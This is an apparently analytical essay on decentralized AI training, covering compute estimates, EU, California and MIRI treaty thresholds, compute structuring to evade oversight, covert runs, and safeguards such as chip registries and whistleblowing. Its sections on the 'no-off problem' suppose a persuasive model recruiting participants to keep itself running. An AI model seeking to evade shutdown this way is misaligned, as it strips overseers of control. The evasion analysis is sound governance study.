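Based on Folding@home and Bitcoin, Epoch AI estimates that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. With longer training runs as well, they could use 50 to 5,000 times as much computation as in 2025. The 30-fold estimate is consistent with the speed calculated from Covenant-72B's rounds, since Folding@home's peak speed was about 35 times as high. It is not consistent with the 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second given for Templar, since Folding@home's peak was less than three times that speed.

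Epoch AI adds that this would let the current growth continue for three to six years, but that range appears to be a mistake. The runs grow 20-fold a year, so 50-fold growth would take 1.3 years and 5,000-fold growth would take 2.8 years. The published range instead fits growth of 4-fold a year, which is how fast the gap closes.

The correction strengthens Epoch AI's main conclusion. Even a network with as much investment as Bitcoin would reach its limit after about three years, and it would need five to catch up. Better chips would raise the limit because the same money would buy more computation, but frontier companies would benefit too.

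### The loss from many nodes

A network of that size would also use its computation less efficiently. Going from one DiLoCo node to eight has the same effect on quality as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI assumes that every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5. Since 10,000 is about 8 multiplied by itself 4.4 times, the total loss would be

1.5^4.4 ≈ 6

A 10,000-node network with Folding@home's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then train a model about as good as one that took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a single data center. The Bitcoin-sized run would be equivalent to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same amount of compute used to train Grok 4.

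Epoch AI calls this a naive estimate, and it could be wrong in either direction. Decoupled DiLoCo's averaging method improved results with 16 learners, so better methods might reduce the loss. But a network can't add nodes without changing anything else. If 10,000 peers had each processed as much text per round as Covenant-72B's did, they would have finished its 1.1 trillion tokens in about nine rounds instead of the actual 6,190, and a model couldn't learn nearly as much from nine shared updates. A project with that many nodes would need to train a much larger model on more text, or give each node less to do.

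In this estimate, a node is a full copy of the model. If home users split each copy between many cards, as in Node-0, 10,000 cards would hold far fewer than 10,000 copies. The loss from combining copies would be smaller, but splitting them would add the difficulties of a pipeline.

### How many gaming cards would it take?

Matching Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days requires a useful speed of about 5.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. An RTX 4090, one of the fastest gaming cards, has a rated speed of about 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Suppose it achieves 20% of that in training. Avraham and colleagues measured 19–22% on the stages of Pluralis-8B that outside contributors worked on. Each card then does 33 trillion useful operations per second, and the number of cards is

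4.8 × 10²³ / (33 trillion × 8.64 million seconds × share of the day spent training)

| Time online per day | Time spent training | RTX 4090s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | about 1,700 |
| 8 hours | 8 hours | about 5,000 |
| 8 hours, including 7 hours to catch up | 1 hour | about 40,000 |

The last row assumes that newcomers take as long to catch up as they did in Pluralis-8B. With RTX 3090s, which have less than half the rated speed, every number in the table would be about 2.3 times as high.

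These numbers are surprisingly small. Node-0 attracted about as many cards as the first row requires, though never all at once. Keeping that many cards working together on a model of Covenant-72B's size would be much harder than finding them. At 16 bytes per parameter, each copy of the model would need at least 49 cards with 24 GB, and all text would have to pass through every card. Pluralis-8B's pipeline had only seven stages, and the 20% speed would probably fall in a much longer one, so the card counts in the table are best read as minimums.

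Matching Grok 4's training compute in 100 days would take about 1,000 times as many cards, or some 5 million RTX 4090s training for eight hours a day. At its peak, Folding@home had a small fraction of that number, and its cards were older and slower.

### The gap in 2026

The runs since December 2025 haven't kept up with the trend. Covenant-72B used about 1.7 times as much computation as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B used less than a tenth as much as Covenant-72B. If computation had kept growing 20-fold a year, it would have increased roughly ninefold by October 2026, to about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and no known decentralized run comes close. A single large run could still restore the trend, but it may not come soon, because Covenant AI has left the network it trained on and Nous Research has turned to smaller experiments.

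The gap to the frontier is about 1,000-fold when measured against Grok 4, which Epoch AI still lists as the largest known training run. Companies often don't disclose how much computation they use, so the real gap may be larger. If frontier training has kept growing 5-fold a year since Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run would now be about seven times as large as Grok 4's, and the gap would be closer to 8,000-fold.

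The supply of hardware makes further growth at the frontier plausible. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the record power capacity of a single AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

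### What companies in the field expect

Companies that build decentralized networks are more optimistic, though they have a commercial interest in the idea. Long, who works at Pluralis, argued in 2024 that decentralized training may eventually produce the best models because it can assemble more computing power than any single company. He compared Bitcoin mining, which used about 17 gigawatts, with the 350,000 H100s Meta planned to buy by the end of that year, which would need 240 megawatts. He also argued that idle time matters less for volunteers' cards, since their owners bought them for other purposes.

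Long's figure of a 70-fold advantage is already out of date. If data centers' record power capacity has doubled every ten months, it has grown about sixfold since he wrote. Long concedes that unpaid volunteer projects peaked at about a hundredth of the computing power Meta was buying in a single year.

Gensyn, which is building its own network for decentralized training, also expects paid networks to outgrow AI data centers "multiple times over". It acknowledges that not all mining capacity can be used for training, and warns that a network can pay for more computing power than anyone wants to use.

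Avraham and colleagues, also at Pluralis, describe the pool of unused consumer and professional GPUs as enormous, and their run gives some evidence of how many owners would take part. Pluralis-8B received 3.3 million requests to join, but on a typical day the requests came from only tens of internet addresses. That was more than enough to keep the run full, but far short of the thousands of cards needed to match Covenant-72B.

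## Whether dispersed training weakens compute-based rules

Covenant-72B, the largest known decentralized training run, used about a twentieth of the computation that triggers the European Union's strictest rules for AI models, and about a two-hundredth of California's threshold. But decentralized networks may grow, and some of their methods could also help a single wealthy developer train a model secretly. A rule that addresses one of these problems may not address the other.

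### The thresholds

The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Act presumes that a model above it poses "systemic risk", a term for dangers specific to the most advanced models. Among other duties, the provider must evaluate the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and can then argue that the model isn't capable enough to pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it matches the most advanced models.

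In its guidelines, the Commission uses a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model is "general-purpose", provided the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of such models have lighter duties, such as documenting the model, following copyright law and publishing a summary of the training data. Open-source projects can skip some of the documentation. A chess program trained with 10²⁴ FLOP still isn't general-purpose, though, and a model below 10²³ FLOP can be if it does many different tasks well. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to the FAQ, full enforcement, including fines, starts on August 2, 2026.

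California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It covers companies that develop models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). Fine-tuning counts towards the total, and the law classes covered companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue as large developers (Secure Privacy, *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained*). Large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk (official digest in CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025).

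The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction, has drafted a much stricter treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. Further training of models that already exist when the treaty begins would be banned above 10²³ FLOP. They chose low limits because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

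Even the lowest of these limits is far beyond what one household can do. Sixteen H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, but an RTX 4090 doing 33 trillion useful operations per second would need almost ten years.

### Where the runs fall

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | EU AI Act | SB 53 | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node-0 | 1.6 × 10²¹ | below both thresholds | below threshold | no approval needed |
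| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10²² | below both thresholds | below threshold | needs approval |
| INTELLECT-2 | up to about 4 × 10²², added to an existing model | modification of an existing model | below threshold | probably needs approval |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | below both thresholds | below threshold | needs approval |
| Consilience | 2.9 × 10²³ | general-purpose model | below threshold | needs approval |
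| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | general-purpose model | below threshold | needs approval |

Many models exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified at least 201 that did and another 126 that might, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general-purpose AI model or not*. The Commission says a model with 1 billion parameters trained on a lot of text typically uses about this much computation. INTELLECT-1 has ten times as many parameters but is below the threshold because Prime Intellect trained it on comparatively little text.

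The figure for INTELLECT-2 is a rough estimate. If every answer had 10,000 tokens and the trainers finished a round every 22 minutes for two weeks, the training itself took about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Generating the answers took about 4.5 times as much compute as that. The draft treaty's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning but doesn't separately mention generating the answers. If that compute isn't counted, INTELLECT-2 would fall just below the threshold for needing approval.

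Under European rules, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. INTELLECT-2, a modified version of QwQ-32B, falls below that threshold. Even if QwQ-32B's developers had trained it on just 1 trillion tokens, a third of that compute would be about 6 × 10²² FLOP, more than INTELLECT-2 used in total.

### Who is responsible when anyone may join

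European law makes a model's provider responsible for it. The FAQ defines the provider as the entity that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. Offering the model for download in the EU counts as putting it on the market, even if the company is based elsewhere. According to the law firm Freshfields, if several parties develop a model together, the provider is typically whoever coordinates them. BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* notes, however, that this depends on the case.

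Under this approach, Covenant AI would most likely be responsible for Covenant-72B, since it planned the run and decided how to train the model. A participant who lent a server for a week probably wouldn't be. By the same reasoning, Prime Intellect and Pluralis would likely be responsible for their own models, so Europe's rules can work for the runs that have taken place so far.

According to Secure Privacy's summary, California's law applies to any entity that "trained or initiated the training" of a model above its compute threshold. A company that starts a public run on other people's machines has "initiated" the training. It is less clear whether each contributor has also "trained" the model, and no run has been large enough to test this. The revenue limit could matter more, because a project that reached 10²⁶ FLOP on donated hardware might have almost no revenue and so wouldn't have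 to publish a safety framework.

MIRI's draft would require governments to stop unapproved runs in their own countries. To approve a run above 10²² FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be physically present at the training facility. A run spread over hundreds of homes has no such facility. Covenant-72B used less than half the computation at which the ban begins, but a permissionless run of its size could hardly take place under this procedure.

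All these rules are harder to apply if nobody coordinates the run. Teutonic I, the model produced by a contest on Bittensor, shows some of the difficulty, because no single miner made the whole model. But the subnet's owner set the rules of the contest, so a regulator still has somebody to contact.

### Wider access to advanced models

Kryś and colleagues expect decentralized training to help spread advanced capabilities, as will better algorithms, more efficient chips and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. They think decentralized training would have the greatest effect if the companies that now publish their models stopped doing so. Reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining are particularly well suited to scattered machines, so a network of them could make an existing model more capable.

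They don't take a position on whether this would be good or bad. They suggest judging it by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it enables beyond what people can already do with other models. They write that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and society has time to develop defenses.

By that measure, the runs so far have added very little risk. Covenant-72B performs about as well as a model from 2023, and INTELLECT-2 hardly differs from the model it started with. Someone who wanted a capable model to misuse would do better to download a recent one. The concern is therefore what networks might produce later, particularly if good models are no longer free to download.

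Dispersed training may also have benefits. Kryś and colleagues mention models that belong to many people instead of a few companies, and training on private data, such as recordings from cars, without the owners having to hand it over.

### Splitting a run between providers

A second concern is that a developer could divide a training run between several cloud companies so that none of them sees its full size. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, and it resembles splitting a bank deposit to stay below a reporting limit. Low-communication methods make it more feasible, although the researchers don't know how likely anyone is to try it.

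Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made a similar argument in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. His main example was a rule requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train a very large model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included such a rule. The rule has to set a limit, because checking every customer would be a huge burden, and a determined developer then knows what limit to stay under.

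Ball wrote mostly about multi-site training, though he called it decentralized. He mentioned that AI training could come to resemble Folding@home, but considered this unlikely.

His argument is strong against customer checks but weaker against the thresholds themselves. The AI Act counts the "cumulative" computation used for a model, and SB 53 and the draft treaty also count the whole run, so a developer who splits a run between four companies has the same legal duties as one who uses a single data center. The risk is that nobody notices when the developer ignores those duties, and a different threshold wouldn't solve that enforcement problem.

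Ball also has an older objection to compute thresholds, which applies wherever the machines are. Developers keep learning to do more with less computation, so a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP in three years, less than Covenant-72B used. This trend probably weakens the thresholds more than dispersed training does. It also makes dispersed training more important, because small networks could then train models that are now beyond them.

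Lawmakers can partly adjust for this. The AI Act lets the Commission designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP and requires it to change the threshold when technology makes that necessary. Ball would prefer governments to build institutions that can cope with widely available AI, and he warns that controlling its development too tightly could drive it underground.

### Could a very large run stay secret?

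Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can regulate computing power, took the opposite view in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, saying that fears about secret training were overstated. Only around a dozen companies own enough chips for a frontier model, even across all their sites, and governments could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of computing power and could share this information to catch customers who split a training run among several providers.

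According to the article, building the sites secretly would also be difficult because each one would still be large and connecting them would require conspicuous work on fiber-optic cables. Later training runs have weakened the cable argument. Covenant-72B's peers used ordinary internet connections, and Google's cross-country test of Decoupled DiLoCo needed only a few gigabits per second. The models trained in both cases were much smaller than frontier models, but the results suggest that new cables may not always be necessary.

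The argument about chips has held up better, since a dispersed run needs just as many chips. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful for the same reason. Large companies can adopt any improvement that decentralized projects make, so whoever has the most chips should stay ahead. They add that fast memory often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, and suggest that export controls could put more emphasis on memory and on the links inside a server.

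However, Heim and Pilz were talking about frontier models. A training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty needs only a hundredth of the computation of one at the threshold in California's SB 53, and far more organizations could afford it. Heim and Pilz's reassurance therefore applies much better to SB 53 than to the treaty.

#### The exception for reinforcement learning

Transformer adds that reinforcement learning could make dispersed training easier because it requires less communication between chips. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, stressed that this was uncertain.

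INTELLECT-2 gives some support to the idea that dispersed training weakens compute-based rules. Participants' machines may have done roughly four fifths of the computing, which a regulator looking only at the central cluster would have missed. But the project still needed that cluster and a good pretrained model to start from, and thresholds can apply when that model is pretrained. California adds the compute used in later training to the original total, while the EU ignores most modifications.

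### Public runs and covert runs

A volunteer run can't be secret, because it has to attract volunteers. Pluralis published its software and instructions for joining, and Covenant AI's peers registered on a public blockchain. Anyone who knows a model's size and the number of tokens it is trained on can estimate the total computation, and an official could join the run to see how it works. If such a project broke the law, the authorities would have little trouble finding out, but they might have more trouble acting against it if the organizers were in another country.

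By contrast, a wealthy owner training a model covertly would avoid recruiting strangers, since any of them could report the run, and could afford data-center chips. The owner would clearly be legally responsible, but the authorities would first have to discover the run.

The software for consumer hardware is useful mainly for public runs. Node-0 splits a model between small cards to get around their limited memory, which is less of a problem on data-center servers. SWARM's routing is for machines that constantly drop out, and Gauntlet and TOPLOC check the work of participants the organizers don't trust. Someone who owns all the machines has much less need for any of this. Gaming cards would also make training a large model harder, since each copy would have to be split between dozens of them.

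Low-communication training, by contrast, is useful to anyone whose machines are far apart. Volunteer projects helped develop it, but so did Google DeepMind, which created DiLoCo, and large companies want such methods for training across their own sites. Ball expects progress because nearly everyone in AI research would benefit, including universities with a few hundred chips each and Chinese developers affected by American export controls. A covert developer wouldn't need Hivemind or Pluralis's software to learn about these methods.

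### Which models the rules could lose

Epoch AI takes a position between Ball's and Transformer's. It doesn't expect decentralized networks to reach the frontier this decade, but argues that they will limit which models rules can reach. The number of gaming cards needed to cross each threshold gives a rough idea of where that limit might be. These figures assume RTX 4090s that train continuously for 100 days at 20% of their rated speed:

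| Threshold | RTX 4090s needed, at minimum |
|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP (EU, general-purpose model) | about 350 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's ban) | about 3,500 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU, systemic risk) | about 35,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (SB 53) | about 350,000 |

A popular project could conceivably find 3,500 cards, but nobody has made that many work together on one model. Even a network with as many RTX 4090s as Folding@home had GPUs at its peak would fall short of California's threshold. Networks of data-center servers could get there sooner. Covenant-72B's training compute would have to grow about 21-fold to reach the EU's main threshold. That would take a year at the growth rate Epoch AI found up to 2025, but growth has been much slower since.

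Rules would therefore become less effective for medium-sized models first. This may matter little for the EU, whose duties below 10²⁵ FLOP mostly concern documentation and copyright, but a great deal for MIRI's treaty, which relies on nobody being able to train a model above 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Switching a network off

Kryś and colleagues also worry about whether a dangerous system could be shut down. They argue that some ability to do so remains even after a model is published, because anyone who wants to run it on a large scale needs specialized chips, usually in a data center, and the authorities can go to the data center's owner. A network whose members coordinate everything among themselves would have no such owner, whether it was training a model or running one.

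Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, regards this as the most serious long-term risk of the kind of network his company, Pluralis, wants to build. Participants in his design earn a share of the model by contributing computing power, and the model stays divided among their machines. It keeps working as long as the remaining machines can hold all of it. To stop it, enough participants would have to give up their income and leave at about the same time, and others would have to resist the temptation to replace them. A sufficiently persuasive model might recruit new participants itself.

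Better protection against cheating would make a dangerous training run harder to stop. If a network checks only some of its participants' work, outsiders could stop a run in an emergency by joining the network and repeatedly paying to submit bad gradients. This would no longer work if the network could check everything with little extra effort. Long writes that physical measures, such as disrupting communication lines, might then be the only option.

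A few companies could have stopped the training runs so far, because the runs relied on central services such as Pluralis's own machines or Cloudflare's storage. The no-off problem would arise only if developers removed these points of control, which several hope to do. Stopping a run doesn't remove copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

#### Does collective training lower the overall risk?

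Long argues that open collective training would make advanced AI safer overall, despite the no-off problem. He expects networks to gather more computing power than any company, which would give developers a reason to cooperate instead of racing each other. Everyone would know what data and methods went into the model, so hiding dangerous behavior in it would be harder. Because nobody could take a complete copy out of the network, no single person could remove the model's safeguards.

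The claim about racing is the weakest. Until networks catch up with the largest companies, they are just more competitors. Their openness is an advantage over companies that keep their training data secret, but knowing the data and methods doesn't reveal everything a model has learned. An open run also lets strangers try to tamper with the model, and checks such as Gauntlet may not catch them.

Keeping the model inside the network would help against misuse if it worked, but Long leaves the technical details to later research. This approach would also leave safety decisions to participants who earn money from the model and who, by his own account, would be reluctant to switch it off. His description of the no-off problem is more convincing than his case that the benefits outweigh it.

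### Safeguards, and how far they reach home cards

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a 2026 study from MIRI, evaluates how feasible evading such rules would be. It recommends countermeasures including whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on a cluster's memory and computing power. MIRI's draft treaty describes in more detail how several such safeguards could work.

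#### Chip registries

Under the draft treaty, any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that the government has declared. Each country would submit a register of these chips with their type, location and serial numbers within 120 days, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, which is practical because very few companies make the most advanced ones.

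A registry works best for large sites. Scher and colleagues believe intelligence services could probably find data centers with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

Home cards would mostly escape registration. An RTX 4090 has about a sixth of an H100's rated speed, so a household would need more than 96 of them to exceed the limit. Under the draft, governments should make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100's worth of computing power, so ordinary purchases of gaming cards would also be left out. It is less certain how the draft would treat the cards at the factory, because it defines AI chips to include graphics cards in general but leaves the precise wording to an annex.

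However, the draft treaty also counts chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. Counted this way, the machines in Pluralis-8B would have had more than twice the computing power the limit allows. A volunteer could legally own a gaming card under the treaty but probably couldn't use it in a run of that size.

#### Inspections

The draft treaty provides for inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power use and network traffic at declared facilities. Inspectors could repeat some of the computations to check that the operator described them truthfully. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Countries could also request inspections of suspicious sites.

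None of this would be practical in private homes. The draft forbids countries from spreading their AI chips across too many places for inspectors to monitor. Built-in controls for remote monitoring could eventually replace some visits, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take another two to five years to develop. They also wouldn't affect the gaming cards people already own.

#### Whistleblowers

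Whistleblowing depends on people rather than hardware, so it could uncover a secret run on any type of chip. The draft treaty includes protection and incentives for people who report violations. SB 53 bars developers above its threshold from punishing employees who report serious dangers or breaches of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

This is a promising safeguard against covert runs, which need skilled staff who are likely to understand what they are working on. It adds little for public volunteer runs, which are already known. The volunteers may have no protection under SB 53, which was written for employees.

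#### Cloud companies

Identity checks and information sharing between cloud companies could help reveal a training run that a developer has split among several of them. Kryś and colleagues say work on these measures is progressing too slowly. The measures wouldn't apply to a graphics card in someone's home, but they could affect the many participants in "volunteer" runs who appear to rent their machines.

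A government that wanted to control a public training run could more easily act against its organizers, or the companies that provide its storage and payments, than against hundreds of households. Scher and colleagues reject monitoring people's computers because they doubt it is possible and consider it morally undesirable even if it is. But they warn that if training keeps becoming more efficient, ordinary home computers will eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, which is one reason they want to restrict research as well as chips.

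## Whether publishing the methods should be restricted

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research on certain subjects, including decentralized training. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they consider it necessary because training keeps getting more efficient. The two versions of Article VIII, which contains the proposal, differ greatly in how much work on decentralized training they would cover.

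### Two versions of Article VIII

The broader version is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The website's *Article VIII* lists five kinds of restricted research. One covers all distributed or decentralized training methods, and any training method "optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware", regardless of how large or dangerous the resulting models might be.

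The version that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is narrower and no longer lists consumer hardware. It covers distributed or decentralized methods that "would enable ASI [artificial superintelligence] development outside of monitored facilities" and training methods designed specifically to evade the treaty's compute thresholds.

| Work | Website version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
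| Hivemind | covered, as decentralized training | doubtful, since its own runs trained very small models |
| DiLoCo | covered, as distributed training | the likeliest of the four, since it works for anyone whose machines are far apart |
| Node-0 | covered twice, as decentralized training and for its use of consumer hardware | doubtful, since the model was small and hard to scale up |
| Covenant-72B | covered, as decentralized training on data-center chips | plausible, since strangers' servers reached almost half the computation at which the treaty's ban begins |

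The website version is easy to apply but covers a lot of harmless work. It would cover even sahajBERT, the volunteers' small Bengali model. It would also cover a better way to fine-tune a small model on a single gaming graphics card, which has nothing to do with training over the internet.

The November version avoids this, but applying it requires predicting which training methods would be enough to build a superintelligence outside a monitored facility. Nobody knows, because nobody has built one. The part about evading thresholds depends on whether a method is meant to evade them, and none of the four projects had that purpose.

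MIRI's shorter, informal *Summary* of the agreement lists distributed or decentralized training as a restricted area without the November condition, but it also says that Article VIII permits research that neither advances AI towards superintelligence nor undermines verification. A reader who sees only the list could easily think the proposal is as broad as the website's.

The exact wording may matter less than who interprets it. Both versions create a Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, that can change the definitions later. In the November version, the United States and China could veto its changes. Scher and colleagues say the division might add, for example, research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently, which would restore part of what the November text left out.

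The drafters write in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the introduction to the website's text, that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law and that their draft is only an illustration. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) leaves it to others to decide which research to restrict, although he says that a ban on decentralized training methods "may be desirable".

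### Controlled and banned research

Article VIII divides restricted research into two classes, controlled and banned. Researchers could continue controlled research, but their government would have to monitor it and let the Research Controls division review it. Governments would have to prevent banned research. Neither version says which class decentralized training would belong to, so the division would decide.

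Whether anyone could publish a method would depend on whether the division banned it or only controlled it. Member countries must not "assist, encourage, or share" banned research, and the examples include funding, hosting, teaching and publishing it. If the division banned DiLoCo, explaining the algorithm in a university course or hosting its code on a website could break the rules. If DiLoCo were only controlled, researchers could presumably still publish improvements to it after a review.

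Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start by restricting publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. This would be much easier than searching for secret experiments. It would affect open-source projects first, because they depend on publishing.

### Nuclear secrets, patents and encryption

Governments have restricted the spread of technical knowledge before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about producing atomic weapons and nuclear fuel secret unless a government commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. This "born secret" rule applies even to what a private researcher works out alone. Scher and colleagues want the Research Controls division they propose to decide which AI research to restrict, as a US agency now decides which nuclear information is secret.

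However, the US government had run the project that built the first atomic bombs, so it already held most of the knowledge it wanted to protect, whereas universities, companies and volunteers developed decentralized training in public. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that banning research is harder when the knowledge is already widespread in the private sector.

Such a ban failed in 1979, when the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the born-secret rule violates the constitutional protection of free speech, and Scher and colleagues describe the question as unresolved. Decentralized training has dozens of publishers, and a ban on its methods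 could fail if even one of them released the information.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets US agencies impose secrecy orders on patent applications that affect national security. An inventor under such an order can't publish or use the invention. Agencies have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography. But the system relies on inventors showing their ideas to the government before anyone else, and someone who posts training code online without applying for a patent skips that review.

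#### The dispute over encryption code

Encryption is the closest parallel because it is also software with both ordinary and dangerous uses. The United States classed it as a "defense article" under its arms export rules until 1996. Scher and colleagues point out that this held back its use by private companies, but they don't discuss the outcome of a researcher's challenge to the restrictions.

In *Bernstein v. United States*, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein argued that he shouldn't need a government license to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. A panel of federal appeals judges agreed in 1999, holding that source code can be a form of speech and that the licensing system unconstitutionally restrained it. The court withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules in early 2000,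 before the rehearing took place. The decision is therefore not binding precedent, but it shows that courts may find restrictions on publishing code unconstitutional.

The Export Administration Regulations, which took over control of commercial encryption, have long excluded most software that is freely available to the public. A library that anyone can download and pass on, such as Hivemind, would normally not need an export license. To restrict such libraries, the government would have to make an exception for AI training code, as it once did for encryption, and would probably face the same constitutional challenge.

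Export rules are stricter for unpublished technology. Under the "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague counts as an export even if both people are in the United States. An international project may therefore find it legally simpler to publish everything than to share privately with a few partners, which is the opposite of what Article VIII is meant to achieve.

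#### Voluntary restraint

Scientists have sometimes agreed to limit their own research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists drew up voluntary guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms and ruled out some of them, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

Developers of decentralized training have made no comparable agreement. Long's essay on the no-off problem is an unusually direct warning from someone in the field, but his company, Pluralis, still published the software for Node-0.

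AI companies have sometimes widened access to their models in stages, but there seems to be no clear example of a decentralized training framework being released this way. Google DeepMind came closest when it published DiLoCo without software for running it over the internet. It gave no sign that safety was the reason, and Prime Intellect released such software within a year.

### The case for restricting publication

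The best argument for a ban on publishing the methods is that these projects have relied heavily on each other's publications. Prime Intellect and Pluralis both built on Hivemind, and Covenant AI built on DiLoCo. Within six years, this exchange took the field from models with a few million parameters to one with 72.7 billion. If each group had kept its work secret, the others would have had to solve the same problems themselves, and some of these small startups might never have solved them.

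A restriction could therefore slow the field down even if some research continued. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research illegal would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its previous level, because most researchers and investors would leave. He calls this figure speculative, and it depends on people believing that governments would enforce the law.

Publication is also irreversible, so a government that allows a method to be published and later finds it dangerous can't take back the copies. There may be little warning, since progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. A comparable jump in decentralized training could make chip tracking much less useful before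 governments had time to respond.

MIRI's own research gives the argument some urgency. Its *Summary* (2026) of its conference papers reports that distributed training could produce models that exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold, even on hardware that wouldn't trigger monitoring. Passing 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest threshold now in law, would take just under $4 billion of hardware. MIRI considers that cost unappealing but not prohibitive for someone determined to build a frontier model.

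But the finding comes from a simulation based on experiments that researchers have already published. If it is correct, the existing literature is already enough for a developer with several billion dollars, and a ban on new papers could only keep the methods from becoming cheaper and more reliable. If the simulation is too optimistic, because methods that work in small experiments fail at the simulated scale, a ban could prevent more but would also be less urgent.

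### What a ban would miss, and what it would cost

The methods in use today are simple enough that people could keep sharing them despite a ban. DiLoCo has five steps, and anyone who has read the paper can explain them to someone else. Scher notes that in AI research generally, algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. Deleting the public copies of Hivemind would inconvenience newcomers more than people who already have it.

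Companies with large data centers would also keep developing these methods for themselves, as Google did with Decoupled DiLoCo. If governments restricted publication but left large training runs legal, the gap between these companies and the open projects would grow, because the companies could continue in private while the open projects lost their main way of working.

That objection is much weaker against MIRI's full treaty. The treaty would also stop the companies' large training runs, so they would have less reason to work on such methods and nowhere to use them at scale. Article VIII therefore makes more sense as part of a worldwide halt than as a single country's law.

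#### Benefits of openness

The most thorough account of the benefits of openness concerns finished models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) examine models whose parameters anyone can download. They argue that these models let more people decide how AI should behave, support research and new products, make it easier for outsiders to find faults, and reduce the risk of many products failing in the same way because they all depend on one company's model.

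Publishing training methods has some of the same benefits. A group that can train its own model can choose the data and rules from the start, and doesn't need a company to keep releasing free models. Kryś and colleagues suggest that cheap, collectively owned models could help individuals and countries avoid losing economic and political power to a few AI providers.

Kapoor and colleagues doubt, however, that open models will do much to reduce the concentration of power among chip makers and cloud companies. Open training software has the same limitation. Covenant-72B's training run was open to everyone in principle, but participants needed data-center servers.

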